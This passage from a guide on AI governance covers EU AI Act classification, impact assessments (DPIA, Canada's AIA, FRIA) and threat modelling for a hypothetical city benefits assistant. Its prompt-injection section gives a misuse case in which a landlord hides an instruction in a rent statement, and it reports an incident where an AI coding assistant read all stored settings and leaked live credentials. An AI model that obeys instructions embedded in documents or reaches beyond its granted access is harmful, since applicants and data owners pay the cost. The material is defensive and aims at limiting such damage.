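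The association had already proposed an alternative in its July response, BSA's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It argued that regulators should consider contracts and acceptable use policies when they classify a system. It also argued that a customer who nevertheless uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose should take over the provider's duties under Article 25, since the original provider may be unable to see or control what the customer does.

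BSA overstates the draft's requirements. Under paragraph 12, a provider must state limits consistently across its materials, which is much easier than making every high-risk use technically impossible. The Commission's position on marketing is also well supported, since Article 3(12) counts promotional materials as evidence of a system's intended purpose.

The objection is stronger where a provider has neither promoted nor excluded a use. The Commission then relies partly on whether the use is foreseeable, but the Act defines a foreseeable use that the provider did not intend as misuse. The best defence of the draft is that a company selling a tool "for any office task" intends it for screening CVs, because that is an office task. On that view, foreseeability helps to show what a broad claim covers, but it would not justify classifying a product as high-risk when its provider has made a narrow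 claim and kept to it.

EU lawmakers can also base a test on a system's capability, as they did in the 2026 regulation. It banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban on selling such systems covers those intended to generate this material. It also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate it without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The provider of a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban just by stating a harmless purpose.

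That ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, suggests that lawmakers did not think intended purpose was enough to control general-purpose tools. But they did not add similar wording to Article 6(2), so a court could conclude that the Commission shouldn't add it through guidelines.

BSA also objects to the rule on connected components. It fears that a company selling a harmless document sorter could take on high-risk duties because a customer built the sorter into a recruitment tool. The draft can be read this way because it denies the filter to a component of such a system but doesn't specify which company must then comply. The final version needs to specify this.

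CDT Europe, by contrast, thinks parts of the draft are too narrow. It wants high-risk status for systems that administer tax credits where these affect access to social support, and for systems that assess pupils during a course as well as at the end. It also opposes excluding systems that use simple statistical methods such as linear regression, which can still be used to refuse someone a loan.

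The guidelines still appear to be a draft. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to start from it, so a provider that disagrees with it would be wise to record its reasons.

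### The timetable and other changes in 2026

The 2026 regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed most of the duties that depend on classification:

| Route to high-risk status | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Lawmakers gave delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

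The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to comply. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The European Union moved this cut-off to the new dates and clarified that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so one lawful sale before the cut-off also exempts later sales of the same model. A company that first sells a CV-sorting program in November 2027 could still be selling the same design years later without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include the city's assistant, must comply by 2 August 2030.

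The regulation also widened an existing permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The permission now extends to deployers and to providers of systems that are not high-risk, if the use is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. This partly resolves the conflict between collecting less data and checking for unequal treatment, but it does not require anyone outside the high-risk category to check.

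A high-risk AI system that meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, now also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Machinery now falls largely under its own safety law instead of the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to that law by 2 August 2028.

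## Impact assessments step by step

Classification determines which duties apply to a system, but the organisation still has to work out whom the system could harm. It does this through an impact assessment, a structured review before deployment that also covers how severe the harm could be and what the organisation will do about it.

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk uses of personal data. Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), before they deploy an automated decision system. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). All three begin with a description of what the system is for, but they rate risk differently and give different people the power to stop a project.

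### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a DPIA when a use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data must carry out the DPIA. For the benefits assistant, that organisation is the city, not the software company.

A DPIA must contain at least four things:

- a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes
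- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate for those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms
- the measures planned to address those risks, including safeguards and security

The assistant's purpose statement supplies most of the description, but necessity and proportionality need more argument. The city would have to explain why the assistant needs the outcomes of someone's earlier applications to find missing information in a new one. If it can't, it should remove that data. It would also have to explain why a clearer form would not solve the problem.

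An impact assessment can take substantial work. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network for data protection officers, combines the DPIA and the FRIA in a 64-page form. Its section on necessity and proportionality covers the purpose, the legal basis, the amount of data, how long the organisation keeps it, and the opinion of the people concerned.

The GDPR does not provide a scale for rating risk. Organisations usually judge how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, then decide whether the risk is "high" without giving it a numerical score. If they have a data protection officer, they must ask for the officer's advice, but they don't have to follow it.

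Under Article 36, the organisation has to consult the data protection authority only if the risk is still high after the planned measures. It must do this before the processing starts. If the city found that the assistant wrongly flags foreign applicants more often, and the city couldn't correct this, it would have to send its assessment to the authority. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases, and can also ban the processing.

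This gives an outsider a veto, but the organisation itself decides whether the remaining risk is high. If the city rates that risk "medium", it has no duty to consult the authority, which may never see the assessment.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Canadian AIA replaces much of this judgement with points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an AIA for technology that assists or replaces human judgement in administrative decisions. A federal department that used the benefits assistant would therefore have to complete one, even though the assistant only makes recommendations.

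The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase. Before the system goes into operation, the department completes it again to check that the answers match what it built, and publishes the final results. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, updated in May 2026, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure mitigation, or what the department has done to manage that risk.

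The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. The table shows how these are divided, with invented scores for the benefits assistant:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Assistant | Reason for the assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 13 | It serves people who are short of money, and some may try to trick it. |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 | An outside company developed it. |
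| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 | It gives reasons, but staff can't fully trace how it reached them. |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 | The decision concerns income support. |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 28 | A delayed payment can leave a family unable to pay rent. |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 | It reads detailed personal and financial information. |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **90** | |

The total is the raw impact score, which the department converts into a percentage of the maximum. A score of up to 25% puts the system in Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% in Level II (moderate impact), up to 75% in Level III (high impact), and above 75% in Level IV (very high impact).

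The assistant's 90 points are 53% of 169, so it starts at Level III.

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consulting people and 67 for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, which in practice means 62, deducts 15% from the raw score, and any other department deducts nothing.

Suppose the department earns 62 points for the assistant because it keeps an audit trail, has a good appeals process and has completed a privacy assessment.

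90 × 0.85 = 76.5

76.5 ÷ 169 = 45%

The assistant moves down to Level II. With 61 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III, so a single point can change the level. The deduction lowers the level of any system whose raw score is just above a boundary. For example, it moves systems with raw scores between 51% and about 59% from Level III to Level II.

Very different measures also count interchangeably toward the mitigation score. A department that earned no points for consultation could still earn the other 67, which is 87% of the maximum and enough for the full deduction.

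Departments that don't know the answer to a question are told to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets less credit. But on risk questions, a department that has never checked how a system affects people could get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem. NIST's guidance is safer here because it allows for a "no-go" decision when an organisation can't map the risks.

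### What the levels require

The level determines the department's duties. These are the main ones in the April 2023 version of the directive:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert, or a peer-reviewed publication | Same as Level II | At least two experts, or a peer-reviewed publication |
| Public notice | None | Notice in plain language | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
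| Human involvement | Not required | Not required | A human makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The duty to explain decisions also grows with the level, from publishing a general explanation of common results to giving people reasons when the department refuses them a benefit. Other duties apply at every level, including testing for bias, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision.

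If the assistant moved from Level III to Level II, the directive would no longer require a human to make the final decision or the department's most senior official to approve the system. Losing these safeguards would be serious, and an audit trail and a privacy assessment, though useful, don't replace either one. The department could still keep caseworkers in charge, as the purpose statement promises, but the directive would not require it to.

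The deduction is defensible because without it, a careful department and a careless one would get the same level for the same system, and the questionnaire would give neither a reason to improve. But a better design would credit each measure only against the risk it reduces. De-identifying data, for example, could lower the data score but not the impact score.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

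The FRIA's two main predecessors are the DPIA and the human rights due diligence that United Nations principles expect of companies, according to *Fundamental rights impact assessments* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation.

Article 27 of the AI Act, which RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, requires a FRIA from three groups that deploy high-risk systems listed in Annex III:

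- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- companies that use AI to rate people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance

Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Most private employers are also exempt, so a company that screens CVs with a high-risk system does not have to do a FRIA unless it provides public services.

Before it first uses the system, the deployer must describe:

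- the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose
- how long and how often it will use it
- the categories of people and groups that the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information from the provider
- how it will carry out human oversight
- what it will do if harm occurs, including internal governance and complaints

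The city's own purpose statement matters here because the software company's documents may describe only a typical benefits office. The city knows that its caseworkers are already behind, that many applicants need an interpreter and that a late payment often leads to an eviction notice. The company could not have assessed these risks while working on the product a year earlier.

The city can rely on an earlier FRIA for a similar case, or on an assessment by the provider, and must update the information if any of the six elements changes. Reusing an assessment saves work, but a provider's assessment would probably miss these local risks.

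The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on an official template. Article 27 does not require the city to wait for approval or, unlike the GDPR, to consult a regulator when the risk remains high. The city decides whether to go ahead, though the authority may intervene under its other powers.

The template is still a draft, on which the European Commission invited comments until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 16 November 2026). The Commission's AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and is recruiting deployers to test it on their own systems. Once the Commission adopts the template, deployers will have to use it, and an online tool will help them fill it in.

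Article 27 lets deployers refer to their DPIA or copy relevant parts of it into the FRIA. This avoids duplicate paperwork but could narrow the assessment. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, found that DPIAs in practice contain limited analysis of rights other than data protection. If the city copies its DPIA, the FRIA may describe in detail who can read the applications but include very little about families who get their money late.

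### Rating each right separately

Article 27 also does not say how to rate a risk. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for doing so, intended for researchers who apply for EU money and the ethics reviewers who assess their projects. Mantelero designed the method to fit the AI Act, but the note, dated May 2026, is advice and not official EU guidance.

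The assessor first plans the assessment by defining its scope and identifying which rights the system could affect, then analyses and manages the risk to each right. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the assessor judges likelihood from the probability of harm and the number of people exposed to it, and severity from the seriousness of the harm and the difficulty of reversing it. Each right gets its own rating of low, medium, high or very high. The assessor does not turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights.

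Here is how the city might rate its assistant. The ratings are illustrative:

| Right | What could go wrong | Likelihood | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | The model reads a nationality from a passport scan | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Equal treatment | The assistant wrongly flags foreign applicants more often | High | High | High |
| Social assistance | A needless check delays a payment and a family can't pay its rent | Medium | Very high | High |
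| Effective remedy | A refusal letter repeats the assistant's wording, so the applicant can't tell what to challenge | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The city could reduce the data protection risk to low by adding the step that extracts only the permitted fields from scanned documents. The equal treatment risk would still be high. To lower it, the city would have to compare wrongful flags across groups and correct the differences, or narrow the task to finding blank fields.

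*APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop program for this kind of assessment in October 2026, and that the program rates four risk indicators for each affected right.

### Whether a total can hide a grave harm

If the city scored each rating from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the four ratings in the table would be 2, 3, 3 and 2, and their average would be 2.5.

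The city then deletes the separate file of applicants' nationality and sex, which reduces the data protection risk from 2 to 1. It also writes clearer refusal letters, which reduces the risk to the right to an effective remedy from 2 to 1. But without the file, the auditors can no longer detect unequal treatment, so the risk of it rises from 3 to 4.

Before: (2 + 3 + 3 + 2) ÷ 4 = 2.5

After: (1 + 4 + 3 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25

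Judged by the average, the system seems to have become safer, although the risk of discrimination is now very high. With separate ratings, the city would see that risk immediately and have to justify it.

The total score in Canada's AIA has the same weakness, although the AIA does not score individual rights in this way. If the department cut the data score by 10 points by using less personal data, the assistant's total would fall from 90 points to 80, or 47%. That would place it in Level II, even though the family that can't pay its rent would be no better off.

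The weights make this worse. The data area is worth up to 55 points and the impact area up to 52. Although no real system would score zero in every other area, one that did would reach only 31%, or Level II, even with the highest possible impact score. Severe effects on people therefore can't raise a system to Level III by themselves.

*How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) reports that officials set the points for each question by judging its importance relative to the others. The points therefore reflect policy choices rather than measurements of how often systems cause harm. Kaye also warns that people can misinterpret such scores, especially when the guidance is poor.

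The published AIA also contains details that can be more useful than the total percentage score. Kaye describes an immigration lawyer, William Tao, who was surprised to find an additional document alongside the AIA for a tool that sorts applications to an international youth work programme. Lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants.

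Separate ratings can still hide serious harm, because each one combines several factors for a single right. Suppose that, out of 50,000 applicants, the assistant causes 20 families a year to lose their homes. An assessor might rate the risk to the right to social assistance as medium, because the harm is devastating but reaches few people. Rating each right separately prevents a gain in privacy from hiding these evictions, but the large number of unharmed applicants could still hide them. Assessors should therefore also rate the risk to especially vulnerable groups separately.

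### The case for scores

Scores are more consistent than written judgements because the same answers always produce the same level, whichever department gives them. Two officials using Mantelero's scale could rate the same delay in payments "medium" and "high", and neither would be clearly wrong. The consistency of scores is still limited, because departments assess themselves and can disagree about the answers.

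Scoring is also fast enough for a small team to try several designs and see how each changes the result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* questionnaire takes at least 35 minutes to complete online, although gathering the information takes longer. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a 2018 design paper, had already proposed transparent scores so that officials could see where risk builds up and how to reduce it. That version also scored each answer in five categories, including effects on people, data management and procedural fairness.

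The AIA's strongest advantage is that duties follow automatically from the score. Dawn Hall, one of the officials responsible for the AIA, told Kaye that the scoring links a system's risk to the strictness of its requirements. A department that reaches Level III must have a human make the final decision, even if its managers would prefer not to. By contrast, if the city rates a risk as "very high" in its FRIA, Article 27 requires it only to describe its response and notify the authority.

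A government can assign duties automatically without adding up different harms. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, proposes a tool called FRIAct that gives each right a separate numerical score. A government could then base the duties on the worst score. If the impact on equal treatment scored "very high", the system would need the strictest review, however well it protected privacy.

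This rule would also give senior officials more systems to approve and less time for each. Most systems that handle benefits, policing or immigration seriously affect at least one right, so many would reach the top level. For decisions about people's income or liberty, the extra work is probably justified, because overlooking a system that leaves people without money for food is worse than individually approving too many.

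### What affected people can do

Applicants know things that points and ratings can't capture. A caseworker may consider a five-day check routine, while someone whose rent is due tomorrow knows what harm the delay would do. None of the three procedures gives applicants much power to act on that knowledge.

The GDPR tells organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", which gives them wide discretion not to. The AIA gives points for consultation, but a department can forgo them. For the FRIA, *Unlocking Ethical AI*, by the law firm Timelex, explains that public-sector deployers are only encouraged to consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article for its limited scope and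 minimal procedural safeguards.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is mainly for public authorities and divides the work into five phases. According to the guide, the assessment is a way to organise discussion of possible harm, and its results must inform the decision to deploy rather than justify it afterwards. For applicants to have any part in that discussion, the city would have to consult them before it signs the contract, while it can still choose a different system or none.

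The guide could also help people whom the city never consults. CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* notes that civil society organisations can use it as a benchmark for judging an authority's assessment. They can do this only if they can see the assessment, which is one reason CECU (2025) wants authorities to publish the results. CECU also wants affected people to have real influence from the start and assessments to be able to stop a deployment.

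Amsterdam's Participation Council could change Smart Check but not stop it. A city that followed the DPIA, AIA or FRIA procedure exactly could overrule its applicants in the same way.

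## Threat modelling from the stated purpose

An impact assessment may record that a leaked application would hurt someone without explaining how it could leak. Engineers can use threat modelling to find out how. They take a description of a system's parts and the data that moves between them, and systematically list the ways someone could attack or abuse the system. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, cite four questions from Adam Shostack, who ran Microsoft's threat modelling unit: what the team is building, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

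A purpose statement gives engineers most of the answer to the first question. It also helps with the second, because they can't recognise abuse of a system until they know its proper use.

### From a purpose to a diagram

Engineers usually start with a data flow diagram, which shows the people and organisations outside the system (external entities), the programs that use or change data (processes), the places that hold data (data stores) and how data moves between them (data flows). For personal data, MDN's *Privacy threat modeling*, a guide for web developers, suggests also noting who can access each item, how long the organisation keeps it and whether it is necessary.

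A simplified diagram of the benefits assistant has two external entities (applicants and caseworkers), three processes (the upload form, the extraction step and the assistant itself) and two data stores (the application database and the log). The engineers then mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that different people or organisations control. Suppose the software company runs the assistant on its own servers:

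| Data flow | Trust boundary |
|---|---|
| An applicant sends an application and attachments to the upload form | Public to city |
| The form saves them in the database | None |
| The extraction step reads a new application | None |
| The extraction step sends the permitted fields to the assistant | City to company |
| The assistant writes a recommendation and a reason to the log | Company to city |
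| A caseworker reads the recommendation | None |
| A caseworker reads the application | None |
| A caseworker records a decision in the log | None |

Data doesn't become trustworthy by crossing a boundary. A letter from a stranger is still untrusted when the extraction step processes it, two data flows after it arrives. An analyst who examines only the marked boundary crossings could miss this.

### The STRIDE checklist

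The engineers now go through the diagram with a checklist. The best known is Microsoft's STRIDE, named after the initials of six threat categories. The definitions below follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen), and the examples are for the benefits assistant.

| Category | Meaning | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a legitimate user or program | A stranger applies in a resident's name | Applicants log in with a verified identity |
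| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission | A clerk deletes an awkward recommendation | Nobody can edit the log |
| Repudiation | A user can deny having done something | A caseworker denies refusing a claim | The log records who made each decision |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | A recommendation quotes another family's file | The assistant reads one application at a time |
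| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable | A prankster uploads thousands of huge files | The form limits the size and number of uploads |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the system normally protects | An applicant gets the assistant to open staff records | The assistant has no access to those records |

Not every category applies to every element. In the standard scheme, analysts check external entities for spoofing and repudiation, and data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They check processes for all six. The assistant's diagram therefore gives 52 combinations to consider:

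(2 entities × 2) + (3 processes × 6) + (2 stores × 3) + (8 flows × 3) = 52

For each combination, STRIDE has a tree of more specific threats. The analyst discards any that don't fit the team's written assumptions, such as whether the network is encrypted.

Every extra capability makes the list longer. If the city let the assistant email applicants, it would add a process and at least two data flows, and so at least 12 more combinations. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a small company's system that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Counted the same way, that would give 166 combinations.

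### Recording and ranking the threats

One common way to record a threat is a misuse case. Software engineers write use cases to describe how someone gets a useful result from a program, and a misuse case describes how someone gets a harmful one. It can include "capture points", where the organisation could prevent or detect the misuse. Here is one for the benefits assistant:

- **Who:** a landlord in a dispute with his tenant.
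- **Aim:** to delay her benefit so that she falls behind on the rent.
- **What happens:** he hides an instruction to the assistant in the rent statement that she has to attach to her application. The assistant recommends a check that the application doesn't need.
- **Capture points:** the extraction step passes on only the rent and the dates. The caseworker sees the assistant's reason beside the original page, and has to finish the check within five working days.

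Without the purpose statement, a list of attackers would probably have left out the landlord. He appears in the statement as one of the people affected, and he supplies a document that the assistant reads.

The team then ranks the threats, usually by likelihood and severity. The same attack can rank differently in different settings. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scores one attack as more severe when the attacker needs no special access than when they need a lot. Anyone can apply for income support, so an attack that starts with an application should usually rank above an equally harmful one that requires a staff password.

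Finally, each serious threat needs a countermeasure and someone responsible for it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked seven developers at the company what would make them use these methods. The developers wanted clear ownership, templates and a link to the ticketing system they already used.

### Prompt injection

STRIDE predates modern AI, so engineers supplement it with lists of attacks on machine learning. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) describes MITRE ATLAS as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. These attacks include poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, and membership inference, in which someone queries a model to learn whether a particular record was in that data. The city can't see how the software company trained its model,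 so it would have to ask the company for evidence about both attacks.

The most obvious threat to the benefits assistant is prompt injection, in which someone writes text that overrides the assistant's instructions, as the landlord does in the misuse case. The assistant contains a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text. The model receives its instructions and the documents it reads in the same form, so it cannot reliably tell them apart.

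This attack can fall under several STRIDE categories. It is tampering if it changes a recommendation, information disclosure if it reveals someone's file, and elevation of privilege if it lets an applicant use the assistant's permissions.

Better models have not removed the threat. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider. In August 2026, Microsoft patched its Copilot assistant after researchers found a chain of flaws that let it leak sensitive data, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

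The extraction step helps because a hidden sentence can't easily pass through a field that accepts only a number or a date. An address field can hold a sentence, however, so the city should check each address against an official list. If the extraction step uses a language model, it is open to the same attack and might pass on a false income. The city should therefore assume that some injections will succeed and design the system to limit the damage they can do.

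### How a narrow purpose limits the damage

Suppose the software company offers a broader product that "supports caseworkers with benefit claims". It can search every file, send emails, open web pages, update records and remember past cases. All of these could be useful under that description. The city's narrower statement gives a reason to remove each one:

| Capability | Why the city's assistant doesn't need it | What an attacker could do with it |
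|---|---|---|
| Searching all files | Each recommendation concerns one application | Find other people's addresses and income |
| Email and web access | Only caseworkers and auditors see the output | Send that information out of the office |
| Changing records | The assistant only recommends | Redirect someone's payments |
| Memory of other people's cases | It uses only the listed data | Influence recommendations about later applicants |

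Reducing an assistant's access to files can matter more than stopping attacks. If the broad assistant, which can search 50,000 files, faces 100 injection attempts and a very good filter stops 99, the one that succeeds could still expose all 50,000 files. If the narrow assistant has a much worse filter and ten attempts succeed, at most ten applications are exposed, because each attacker reaches only one, and most of those attackers would be reading their own. These numbers are invented, but the difference in scale is realistic for any system that holds many people's records.

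Even with narrow access, the assistant can still make wrong recommendations. The landlord's attack needs none of the removed capabilities, and a dishonest applicant could get the assistant to overlook a gap in his form. The random sample of unflagged applications would catch only some of these cases.

This restriction also makes the product less useful, because caseworkers may want help searching old files and writing letters. The city could buy a second assistant for those jobs and never let it read applicants' attachments. Then no single program would both read strangers' documents and have the power to do much with them. Two assistants cost more than one general assistant, and staff may find the arrangement annoying, but it is easier to defend.

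Broad access can turn a small failure into a serious one, even without an attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a 2026 incident in which a company's AI coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the settings stored on the computer and leaked credentials, including live passwords and access tokens for human resources. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

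A code review needs the code and perhaps a few settings, but not human resources tokens. If the company had applied least privilege by keeping those tokens out of the assistant's reach, the missing file would probably have caused only an error message.

### The privacy checklist

STRIDE mainly protects a system from people who break its rules. The city could deal with every STRIDE threat and still collect far more about its applicants than it needs. LINDDUN, a framework developed at the Belgian university KU Leuven, covers threats to privacy that can come from the organisation itself. Its seven categories, under the names in Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*, are:

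- **Linking:** someone connects separate pieces of data about a person, such as two applications from the same phone.
- **Identifying:** someone works out whom a record is about. An auditor may recognise the only family of a certain nationality and size.
- **Non-repudiation:** a person can't deny something she did or said, such as reporting her landlord.
- **Detecting:** someone learns that a record exists without reading it. An error message about a duplicate address could tell a landlord that his tenant has applied for benefits.
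- **Data disclosure:** the organisation collects, keeps or shares more personal data than it should.
- **Unawareness:** people don't know what happens to their data. An applicant's employer may never learn that the assistant reads his letter.
- **Non-compliance:** the organisation breaks the law or its own policy, for example by keeping the log too long.

The two checklists conflict over denial. In STRIDE, it is a threat if a user *can* deny an action, while in LINDDUN it is a threat if they *can't*. The city wants proof of which caseworker refused a claim, but the same log may preserve proof that an applicant reported an abusive partner. A purpose statement helps settle this because it shows whose actions the log has to prove. In this case it has to prove the caseworkers' actions, so it can record their decisions and leave out what applicants wrote.

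The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, notes that threat modelling is not mandatory and does not replace a DPIA, although its scenarios can improve one. AEPD found drawbacks in using LINDDUN for this and has proposed its own framework, LIINE4DU, which focuses on people's rights and freedoms. There is less evidence about how well analysts apply LINDDUN than about how well they apply STRIDE. *Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (2014) reports three studies whose results were encouraging overall but showed areas for improvement.

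### From attackers to affected people

Microsoft also has a method called harms modelling, which extends the exercise from attackers to anyone the system might hurt. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* tells teams to do it once they have defined the technology's purpose, its uses and its stakeholders. The stakeholders include bystanders and marginalised groups as well as customers. The team then completes four kinds of sentence, which might read like this for the benefits assistant:

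- **Intended use:** if caseworkers use the recommendations to choose which applications to check, a cleaner with irregular wages could wait longer for her money.
- **Unintended use:** if a manager tries to use the log to rank caseworkers, they could start approving doubtful claims to look fast.
- **System error:** if the extraction step misreads a handwritten rent figure, an applicant could have to send the same papers twice.
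- **Misuse:** a landlord could use a doctored rent statement to delay his tenant's benefit.

Only the last of these needs an attacker. The cleaner's delay happens when everything works as designed, so STRIDE would not catch it. To prevent it, the city would have to change the task, perhaps by telling the assistant not to treat irregular wages as an inconsistency.

The method is qualitative, and its results depend on who takes part. Microsoft recommends a mix of developers, data scientists, designers, user researchers and business decision-makers, all of them involved in building the product. That mix leaves out benefit recipients, whom the city could invite.

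### How many threats analysts find

Scandariato and colleagues, who published their study of STRIDE in 2015, were the first to measure how well people apply it. In its main part, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. Two of the researchers decided which threats on the STRIDE checklist applied, then compared them with the teams' reports using two measures:

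precision = correct threats reported ÷ all threats reported

recall = correct threats reported ÷ all threats that applied

Average precision was 81%, but average recall was 36%. A typical team reported about 21 correct threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. The next year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that had some security features, with a precision of 76% and a recall of 31%.

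The students did not find the method difficult and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. They took 33 minutes on average to find each correct threat, but teams that spent longer did not find more. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52.

If reviewers foresaw only 36% of harms instead of 70%, the share of harm prevented in the earlier illustrative chain would fall from about 25% to 13%. However, the students' recall may be a poor guide to professionals' recall. The researchers also counted only threats on the STRIDE checklist, so finding or missing a real threat outside it did not affect a team's recall.

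Threat modelling seemed to improve the students' designs. Before using STRIDE, all four of the later teams assumed that the system would somehow check who its users were. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, encrypted logins and sessions that expire. This is only weak evidence, because there were just four teams and no control group.

Another problem, found in industry, is that threats can be correct but described too vaguely to use. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats. None was wrong, but 15 had so little detail that the researchers could not identify an attack or a weakness. A second team used a variant designed to produce a shorter list, and all 13 of its threats were usable. Small changes to the method may matter less, since *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) found no significant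 difference between the two variants.

### Threat modelling for AI systems and with AI help

Checklists made for AI still have large gaps. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three of them to the system that reads emails and PDFs, then compared the results with ten threats to language model applications listed by OWASP, a security organisation. Nine of the ten were relevant to the system. Two of the checklists covered four of the nine, and the third covered three and missed prompt injection.

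None of the three methods found threats from compromised outside components or from "excessive agency" (giving a model too much power to act without human checks). This is a serious gap for a system like the benefits assistant, but a purpose statement can partly fill it. A reviewer who reads that the assistant "only recommends" has a reason to ask why it can change a record, even if no checklist prompts the question. The study covered only one system, and the researchers were cautious in matching threats to the OWASP list, so the methods may do somewhat better elsewhere.

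AI tools can also help find threats. Adamov and colleagues tested ThreMoLIA, their tool built on OpenAI's GPT-5, on two applications that other people had deliberately built with known flaws. In its best results, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, while Microsoft's older threat modelling tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA found all ten flaws in an AI customer support service, and Microsoft's tool found none of them.

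But the researchers did not count false alarms. A tool that listed every imaginable threat would score 100% on this measure, even though the city would have to review the whole list. ThreMoLIA's best result on one application also combined the output of two configurations, while Microsoft's tool ran once.

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models that six AI tools produced for two biometric login systems. The tools performed poorly relative to human analysts, especially on the threats that experts find. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight small open models on an easier task, sorting six known threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories, and found them too unreliable. The study did not test the most capable models,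 which may do much better.

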